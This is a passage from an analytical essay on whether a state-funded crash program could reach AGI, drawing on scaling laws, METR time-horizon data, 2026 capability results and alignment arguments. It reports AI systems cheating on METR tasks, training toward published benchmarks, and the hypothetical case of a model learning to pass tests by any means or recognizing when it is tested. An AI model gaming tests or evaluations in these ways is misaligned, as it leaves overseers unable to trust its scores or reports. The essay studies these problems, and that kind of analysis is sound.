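Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, report a recipe that moves this limit. They train very large models on the same text many times, penalize large parameter values much more strongly to discourage memorization, and average the predictions of several models. With this recipe, loss kept falling as they added compute on fixed data, whereas with older recipes it rose.

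Their new scaling law adds terms for repetition and for the number of models. With 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla rule caps model size at 250 billion parameters. At a budget of 10²⁹ FLOP, about 170,000 times Chinchilla's, the recommended total across all models under the new law is nearly 7,000 times as many parameters. Nobody has trained anything like that. The researchers checked their rule for training settings at up to 16 times the compute used to fit it, so the figure for 10²⁹ FLOP is a long extrapolation.

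Supporters of premise 3 can argue that this result turns a shortage of text into a need for chips, which a state can buy. Skeptics can reply that the obstacle looked immovable until somebody changed the training recipe. Vegesna and colleagues also estimate that people learn from about 200 million tokens and are a million times more data-efficient than AI, "with no good explanation". If AGI requires closing that gap, it may require an idea that researchers don't yet have.

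### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Developers have also learned to get more from the same compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that reaching the same performance took about 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012. The paper treats this gain mostly as a steady improvement that helped small and large models alike, since its data showed little sign that newer methods changed the exponents in the scaling laws.

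Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most changes had reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and all the tested changes together by less than a factor of ten. Adding estimates for untested improvements still left the total below a factor of 100.

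Their explanation is that some important algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning they help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. The biggest example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. It can compare all the words in a passage directly, whereas the leading earlier design, the LSTM, reads them in order and carries a running summary forward.

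In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimate a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data multiplies the gain by another 3.7, because the mistake in the 2020 advice hardly matters for small models but grows with scale. Everything else they counted multiplies it by about 2.6. The total gain is roughly 3,400-fold, and on a logarithmic scale the transformer and Chinchilla's balance account for 88% of it.

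The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 depends on extending two fitted lines a long way. Better tuning of the LSTM might also narrow the gap. The transformer's lead grew within the measured range, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Data improvements follow a different pattern. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public datasets and training recipes from a six-year period. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. These results don't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, since the transformer was already in use by 2019 and the test runs were small. A large organization can also divide the work of cleaning and selecting text among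 many people and test the results quickly, which fits premise 3 better than waiting for another advance like the transformer.

Scale-dependence has become important in forecasts of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) considers a future in which algorithms improve rapidly while the supply of chips stays about the same. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm saves only about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If developers discover the algorithm and then expand their clusters, part of the measured gain comes from the additional chips.

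*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version, in which a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough compute to exploit it. Davidson thinks the practical effect is small, because companies probably compare each new method with one only a few months old. In another invented example, a company calculates an efficiency gain of about 3.3 from one year's algorithms. Testing them with the previous year's compute gives 2.5, still a large improvement. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

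Finding algorithms whose benefits depend on scale is scientific work that requires industrial equipment. Nobody in 2016 could have scheduled the invention of the transformer, and a researcher with a small computer could easily have underrated it. Similarly, Los Alamos discovered the problem with plutonium-240 only once a reactor could supply samples.

A state that bought an enormous cluster could therefore train larger versions of today's models and also test ideas that look useless in small runs. Its researchers would still have to think of the ideas, and each full-scale test would use chips that could otherwise train the next model. OpenAI's forecasts take little compute, but they do not remove the need for these tests, because they predict how one recipe will scale, and a new recipe may need a new curve.

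### Fitted curves and the rocket equation

Apollo's planners could trust the rocket equation for rockets nobody had built, because it follows from Newton's laws and they could measure each quantity in it separately. Scaling laws have no such foundation. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of the scaling laws they proposed, which made it hard to tell when to trust them. They compared the laws to the rules that describe a gas's pressure and temperature, and hoped someone would find a theory that explains scaling laws as the theory of molecules explains those rules.

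Hoffmann and colleagues did have some theory to draw on. Mathematical results for simpler networks and training methods suggested that both exponents might be 1/2, but the fitted values were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Halving each penalty therefore takes nearly eight times the parameters and twelve times the data, rather than the four times of each that exponents of 1/2 would require.

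Theorists have since derived scaling laws for toy models. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each word only from the one before it. In any language, a few words are very common and most are rare, and the paper shows how this pattern can lead to a power law when the model has limited capacity. The predictions closely matched experiments on real text. But the paper also says that explanations from first principles "remain limited even in simple settings", and frontier models are far more complex than this one.

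Without a theory, researchers have to choose the shape of the curve partly by trial. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative on several collections of training runs. Fitted to a limited selection of runs from one collection, the Chinchilla formula had about four times as much error on the runs furthest from the fitted range as on runs within it. The alternative cut the error on those furthest runs by more than four-fifths. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve fitting could change a study's conclusions, and that there is "no known set of actions which can guarantee a good scaling law fit".

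Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their scaling laws would fail at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, where two of their formulas contradicted each other. They suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Two years later, Chinchilla was trained with close to that much compute, and models have kept improving since. The contradiction arose because the 2020 recipe increased training data only slowly as compute grew, and Hoffmann and colleagues removed it with a recipe that increased data faster.

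A crash program that began in 2020 would probably have followed that year's advice on scaling. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, doing so would have wasted nearly three-quarters of its compute at 2023 scale. That is a serious loss, but the Manhattan Project overran its first budget by much more and still succeeded. Missing the transformer, or the discovery that models can learn to use thinking time, would have been a bigger problem, and a planner could not have found either by extending a scaling curve.

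Training the next model to a lower loss with a known recipe is therefore an engineering target. Developers can list the work, estimate its cost and forecast the result, even though they don't fully understand why the forecast works. Eighteenth-century engineers improved the steam engine with even less understanding of why it worked. Premise 3, however, is about AGI. Apollo's planners knew the change in velocity they had to reach, but nobody has worked out what loss, or what pass rate on practice problems, would make a model AGI.

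## Generalization and agency: what the curves do not predict

Developers can forecast the next model's loss, but they usually have to train the model to find out what it can do. Premise 3 depends on what models can do, since AGI means matching people at nearly all cognitive work. Most of the doubt concerns generalization, which is how well a model performs on cases unlike its training data, and agency, which is a system's ability to pursue a goal through many steps, correcting itself as it goes.

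### From loss to abilities

Loss is an average over every token in a test text, and most tokens have little to do with any difficult skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step of a hard argument, and a new model raises the probability of the right step from 1% to 50%. Loss on those tokens falls by ln(50), or about 3.9, but average loss falls by only 0.0004. By comparison, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a drop of 0.09 from a hundredfold increase in compute, so a developer who watched only the loss would probably miss the new skill.

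On long tasks, small changes in accuracy per step produce large changes in the success rate. If a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 0.6% of its attempts. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Anyone who measured only whether the job was finished would see a sudden jump.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict from loss, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Loss on a question depends only on the probability the model gives the correct answer, while the score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong ones. For example, the probability of the correct answer might rise from 30% to 35% while that of a wrong answer rises from 25% to 40%. The model's loss improves,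 but it now gets the question wrong.

Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho checked how often such problems matter in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They reanalyzed published results and found that in only 39% of cases performance followed a simple trend as loss fell. In the others, performance jumped, got worse or showed no clear pattern, and small changes to the experimental setup could alter the trend completely.

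Training data explains part of the variation. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the data largely determines how loss on one body of text translates into loss on another, while model size and network design matter much less. More training can also make a model worse. Jacob Springer and colleagues (2025) taught two versions of a small model to follow instructions. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens then scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one that had stopped at 2.3 trillion.

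Forecasts for a particular test can still work well, as OpenAI's did for most of its programming problems before GPT-4. But forecasters need an existing test that smaller models can partly pass, because if every small model scores zero, they have no curve to extend. A sponsor of an AGI program would need forecasts for abilities that no model has yet shown.

### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a research-focused company. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental.

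Sutskever was puzzled that models did extremely well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspected that companies were choosing practice problems for reinforcement learning with the published tests in mind. If a model generalizes poorly, that practice raises its test scores without making it much better at other work.

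Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. He and Patel both expected a second student, who practices for 100 hours and also does well, to have the better career.

One reply is that evolution gave people a head start that models have to make up with data. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, since our ancestors needed both for millions of years. But people also learn algebra and programming reliably from few examples, and our ancestors did neither. He concluded that humans may have a better way of learning. Vegesna and colleagues estimate that people are a million times more data-efficient than AI, which fits this view but does not identify the cause.

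Sutskever thought part of the answer might be a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong, whereas in the simplest form of reinforcement learning a model may take thousands of steps before its answer is scored. But Sutskever expected better value functions mainly to speed up learning, and did not think they would close the gap in generalization.

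He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas nobody can order researchers to have an idea. He did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he expected a return to research "with big computers".

This almost directly contradicts premise 3, and it also concerns how much equipment a search for ideas needs. Sutskever pointed out that none of the experiments in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. Patel objected that people adopted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, which supports Patel.

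Sutskever had an interest in this conclusion. SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than the largest laboratories, so its prospects were better if ideas mattered more than chips. He also declined to describe the learning principle he had in mind, so nobody could check that part of his case.

Many researchers already shared his doubt about scaling. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in which 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The wording doesn't specify how much a method can change and still count as current. Reasoning models were only months old when the survey appeared, and respondents may have disagreed about whether they were part of the current approach or the kind of new idea the field needed.

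The disagreement has continued through several generations of models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* noted that a growing number of researchers considered language models a dead end and wanted new architectures.

### The record since

A year later the results were far better than most skeptics and most enthusiasts had expected. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Understanding AI* reported that month that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. According to Alpöge's account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge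 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about what approximations computers can find efficiently. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

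Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions, designed to test whether a system can work out new rules.

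These results rule out the idea that models only recombine solutions they have already seen, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. They are less damaging to Sutskever's argument, since his heavily drilled student might well prove famous theorems if the drill was in mathematics. With intensive practice in one field, a system that generalizes poorly by human standards can now solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

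The 2026 record also provides little evidence about whether scaling alone produced the progress. Todd showed that people underestimated how fast models would improve, but a steady supply of new ideas could have contributed to that improvement. Most of the AAAI's respondents thought the methods of early 2025 were insufficient, and they could have been right even if researchers have since added what was missing.

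Success also varied within mathematics. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt, and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them (about 9%). That is a very high rate for open problems, but it also shows that the most famous proofs were selected from a much larger number of attempts.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, so developers can score millions of attempts automatically. They can't score the choice of a research direction or the quality of a report this way, and the consequences may take years to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the central question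 as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

Developers can ask another model to grade work that no program can check. This helps only if the grader has good judgment, and a model trained against a poor grader may learn to get high scores without improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested something close to this in November 2026. It asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. It also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use.

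Models improved somewhat on that second task. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below" it (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). METR had too few such tasks to establish a reliable trend. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended work did not surprise him.

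The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65% when graded by the standards Epoch expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Their paper, *We tried to automate Epoch*, suggests that models look better on ordinary benchmarks because designers usually calibrate these tests against earlier AI and choose tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train for the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None met the standard for an Epoch employee, including the two that led Epoch's general index of capabilities.

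Proofs are therefore some evidence about uncheckable work, but not conclusive evidence. Alpöge's collaboration required Claude to decide which lines of attack were worth pursuing, and no program can score that decision when a mathematician makes it. Checking the final proof may have been enough to teach good judgment about this. It is still unclear whether the same thing can happen in a field without a final check.

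### How long a task can models finish?

The best-known measurement of agency is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, then gave AI agents the same tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model runs.

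METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form:

success rate = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*]

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. So a model with a long horizon can still fail often on fairly short tasks.

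OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports METR's latest results. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal. That is about a tenfold increase per year. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of seven months, or just over a threefold increase per year.

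Even people who follow these numbers closely have been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an earlier forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours.

A January note from METR (2026) put the usual margin of error for these measurements at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the best models of the time. A "work week" could therefore mean anything from 20 to 80 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the earlier collection took people 16 hours or more. METR has since added much longer tasks, but has had to estimate most of the human times instead of measuring them.

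Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026 METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large moves any projected date by about four months. The choice of trend has a bigger effect, since going from 40 hours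 to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 20 months at the recent rate and more than three years at the older one.

Both projections assume that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with data from 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth on METR's chart was easier than it looked, which makes the continued growth at longer lengths more impressive. Equal distances on the chart also need not be equal steps toward AGI.

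METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the results as a measure of the ability to do whole jobs. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer, and someone who knows the code would often be much faster. Success also varied among tasks of similar length. Of those that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

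### Research tasks inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well the company's agents did work given to them by its own researchers. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

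The overall figure implies that agents succeed about half the time on internal tasks of two or three hours. In METR's results, which come from cleaner tasks, agents reach that success rate on tasks that take a work week, perhaps fifteen times as long. The comparison is rough, because researchers choose what to delegate. As agents improve, people probably hand them harder work, so a doubling in the success rate may understate the progress.

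In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam (2026) made a stricter comparison, at an 80% success rate. Naam estimated that models could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The gap had roughly tripled since June, which suggests that ability on clean tasks is growing faster than ability on messy ones.

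But newer models are also helping people do real work faster. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. With Fable 5, people needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because a script's speed is easy to measure, the experiment is better evidence about research with easily checked results than about choosing what to study.

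### Adding more agents

If one agent cannot finish a large project, a developer can run many in parallel, in a group known as a swarm. Swarms matter for premise 3 because a government could buy a bigger swarm as easily as a bigger cluster. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubted that large numbers of agents would dramatically increase capability.

Toby Ord had analyzed the returns from running more agents a few weeks earlier, as Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 475*. With ten times as many agents, only three to five times as much gets done, partly because agents duplicate or interfere with one another's work. If that ratio held at every scale, a million agents would achieve about 700 to 16,000 times as much as one. The main benefit is speed, since four agents working together finish in half the time a single agent takes, though they use about twice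 as much computation in total.

The structure of the task also limits how much extra agents can help. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates projects as networks of steps, each of which can start only when the steps before it are complete. Extra agents can take on steps when many are ready at once, but in a single long chain all but one agent would be idle, as Amdahl's law implies.

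Others drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same developments. Ord had hoped the returns would be lower, and Clark takes the analysis as evidence that swarms make runaway AI progress more likely. The business professor Ethan Mollick (2026, *The Dot and the Swarm*) had expected people to spend years working out how to organize groups of agents, much as they had to learn to run companies, but the agents learned to organize the work themselves. He took this as another case of Sutton's bitter lesson.

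These views conflict less than they appear to. A swarm of agents can complete a known list of steps faster than a single agent, and may be able to write the list itself. Diminishing returns neither prove nor rule out that a swarm can also produce an idea no single agent would have.

The most direct evidence comes from AI research itself. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI probably accounted for most of the increase, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence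 had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation from this result leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had calculated in September that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A doubled pace does not refute this calculation, because research could run twice as fast this year and then slow as problems get harder. Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

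### Continual learning

People keep learning after their education ends. A new employee makes mistakes, learns how the organization works and is far more useful after six months than on the first day. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can consider at once, but a new session starts with the same parameters as the last.

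Continual learning would let a model improve permanently from its own experience. The obvious method is to keep adjusting the model's parameters while people use it. But training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers would also need to decide which experiences the model should learn from, and most experiences come without a score.

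Continual learning is central to Sutskever's account of AGI. He argued that the usual definition, a finished system that can already do every job, would exclude humans, who know little about most jobs but can learn them. He instead imagined something like a brilliant 15-year-old, sent out to learn programming or medicine by doing it. Patel suggested that if copies of one model learned different jobs and pooled their knowledge, the result could become superintelligent without another research breakthrough.

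Supporters of current methods reply that a model can keep what it learns outside its parameters. An agent can write notes, save working code and search its records later. Mollick observes that engineers once built elaborate systems to feed models the right information, but newer models learned to find it themselves. The Riemann proof's seventeen million lines are almost certainly far more than a model could read at once, so the work must have depended on storing results and building on them.

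Lean made that kind of memory unusually reliable because every stored result was known to be correct. Notes from an ordinary job are often incomplete or wrong, and much of what experienced people know is never written down. METR's human testers were more like freelancers than long-time staff, so a model that matches them on a week-long task has not shown that it could match someone with years on the project. It may need continual learning to do that, or good notes and a long context window might be enough. No published measurement yet settles whether continual learning is necessary.

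### What would show that no new idea is needed?

A long list of impressive results would not be enough, because developers might have needed a new idea for each one. Supporters of premise 3 would have to show that known methods improve the abilities in dispute, at a rate that somebody can forecast. Several tests would help:

- **Transfer to fields without practice.** A developer could leave one field out of reinforcement learning entirely and train models of increasing size on everything else. Steady improvement in the missing field would be strong evidence against Sutskever.
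- **Judgment at scale.** METR could collect enough open-ended tasks to draw a trend. If the results rose smoothly with compute, and staff began to adopt evaluations that models had designed, the divide between checkable and uncheckable work would matter much less.
- **A shrinking gap with real work.** Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 should fall as models improve. So far they have grown.
- **Learning on the job.** An employer could compare an agent that has spent six months on a project with a fresh copy of the same model. The experienced agent should improve about as much as a person would, on tasks that its notes do not simply answer.

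In each case, forecasters should publish their predictions before the larger model exists, and developers should keep the training recipe fixed. OpenAI did roughly this for GPT-4's loss. Without a fixed recipe, nobody can tell whether a better result came from more compute or from a new idea.

Failure would be harder to interpret. If a model fell short, a planner could not tell whether it needed only ten times as much compute or a new idea until somebody had paid for the extra compute.

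The plutonium bomb's designers had a quick way to find out what was missing. An advocate could also argue that a crash program for AGI could start with some ideas still missing, if AI agents now help researchers find and test ideas quickly enough. METR's findings at Anthropic make that more plausible than it was in 2025, but a sponsor could not use them to predict when the program would succeed.

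## Alignment: the part with no agreed test of success

A government that paid for AGI would want a system it could trust, so premise 3 has to hold for alignment as well as for capability. Developers can measure how a model's loss falls as they add compute, but they have no comparable measure for alignment and disagree about what would count as solving it.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

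The Manhattan Project faced a danger that nobody could study by trial and error. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the theorists at Oppenheimer's Berkeley meeting, asked whether a fission bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that fusion heated the surrounding air enough to fuse it too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, thought accepting Nazi rule would be better than running that risk, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

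Theorists answered the question by calculation. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview that Emil Konopinski's work there had settled it, according to a transcript quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602.

Their method was to compare two rates. Burning air can keep burning only if fusion supplies energy at least as fast as the air loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei, and this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The safety factor is the ratio between the two:

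safety factor = energy lost to radiation / energy gained from fusion

If the factor stays above 1 at every temperature, the reaction always dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists chose pessimistic values. They treated every collision between nuclei as a reaction, which gave a cross section of about 2 barns (a barn is a unit of target area), while measured reactions between neutrons and nitrogen had peaked at about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the figure for the most dangerous likely reaction, and that all this energy stayed where the reaction happened.

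Even with these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor was lowest, about 1.6, at just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. No planned bomb could come close to heating enough air to that temperature. The smallest region that could sustain the reaction was a ball of air about 57 meters in radius, and heating it would take the energy of more than a thousand tons of completely fissioned uranium, compared with the roughly one kilogram that fissioned in the Hiroshima bomb.

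A factor of 1.6 is a modest margin, and the three physicists wrote that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and that further work was highly desirable. Physicists with a good theory can still overlook a reaction. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

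### What a calculation for AI would need

LA-602 was possible because physicists could list the reactions, put an upper limit on each one and trust the same laws to hold at temperatures nobody had produced. An equivalent calculation for AI would start with a danger expressed as a number, such as the chance that a model with real power would act against its developers. It would also need a list of the ways training could produce such behavior, and an upper limit on each that still held for models more capable than any yet built.

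Alignment has no agreed test of success, mainly because training rewards what a model does, and different goals can lead to the same behavior. Suppose a model earns a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. It might learn to write good programs, or it might learn to pass the tests by any available means. Its score will be the same either way until it meets a task on which cheating is easier than writing a good program. Scaling laws can help predict the score, but no known law predicts which goal the model will learn, and researchers cannot yet reliably identify that goal from the model's parameters.

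The closest substitute for an agreed test is a written argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment in high-stakes settings into eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of how those models behave.

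Such a case is weaker if its parts could all be wrong for the same reason. If each of four lines of evidence had an independent one-in-five chance of missing a problem, all four would miss it about once in 600 cases. If they shared a blind spot, they could all miss the problem as often as once in five cases. Anthropic acknowledges one possible blind spot in the report's limitations, where it says that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. It also says that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. Konopinski and colleagues could rule out the equivalent surprise for nitrogen because their calculation covered the whole range of temperatures.

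### Rocketry before Newton

Some researchers think alignment lacks a basic theory. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a world where people have built aircraft and simple rockets by trial and error but have never discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Most people assume a pilot can point the rocket at the moon and steer. Beth, a character working on how to get there, says nobody knows which way to point it.

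Beth's team studies how to fire a cannonball fast enough to circle the Earth forever, assuming a perfectly round planet with no air. Her friend Alfonso objects that nobody wants to do this and that real rockets are nothing like cannonballs. She replies, in effect, that people who cannot solve even this simplified problem must be confused about something basic, and that better engines and more careful pilots won't fix the confusion.

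The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had used the comparison before. Its *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* divides a moon mission into building a rocket that can safely leave the Earth, choosing where to land, and working out how to get there. For AI, choosing where to land corresponds to deciding what the system should value. Alignment, in MIRI's sense, is the problem of getting a system to pursue any chosen goal at all. As a benchmark, MIRI asks whether anyone could program a computer with unlimited computing power to reliably make as much diamond as possible. A solution would complete a large share of the research, even though the goal itself isn't useful.

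One objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that engineers often succeed without a theory, as Rocketdyne did with the F-1. But Rocketdyne could lose an engine and build another, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on the further claim that the builders of a sufficiently capable, badly aligned system would not get a second attempt. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. If they do, developers can make their mistakes on weaker models, when they can still recover from them.

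Since 2018, language models have learned from human text to understand fairly well what a person means by a request, which many people had expected to be very hard. This has weakened one part of the argument. Yudkowsky's side answers that a system can understand what people want without being motivated to provide it. MIRI's mathematical approach did not produce the foundational theory it sought. By the early 2020s, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares thought their own alignment research had failed, and they knew of no replacement promising enough to pursue.

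### From the steam engine to P versus NP

Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* described three scenarios for how hard the problem is, without choosing one. In the optimistic scenario, techniques that already existed would be largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like an easier one until quite late, and said developers should assume they could be in it until they had good evidence otherwise.

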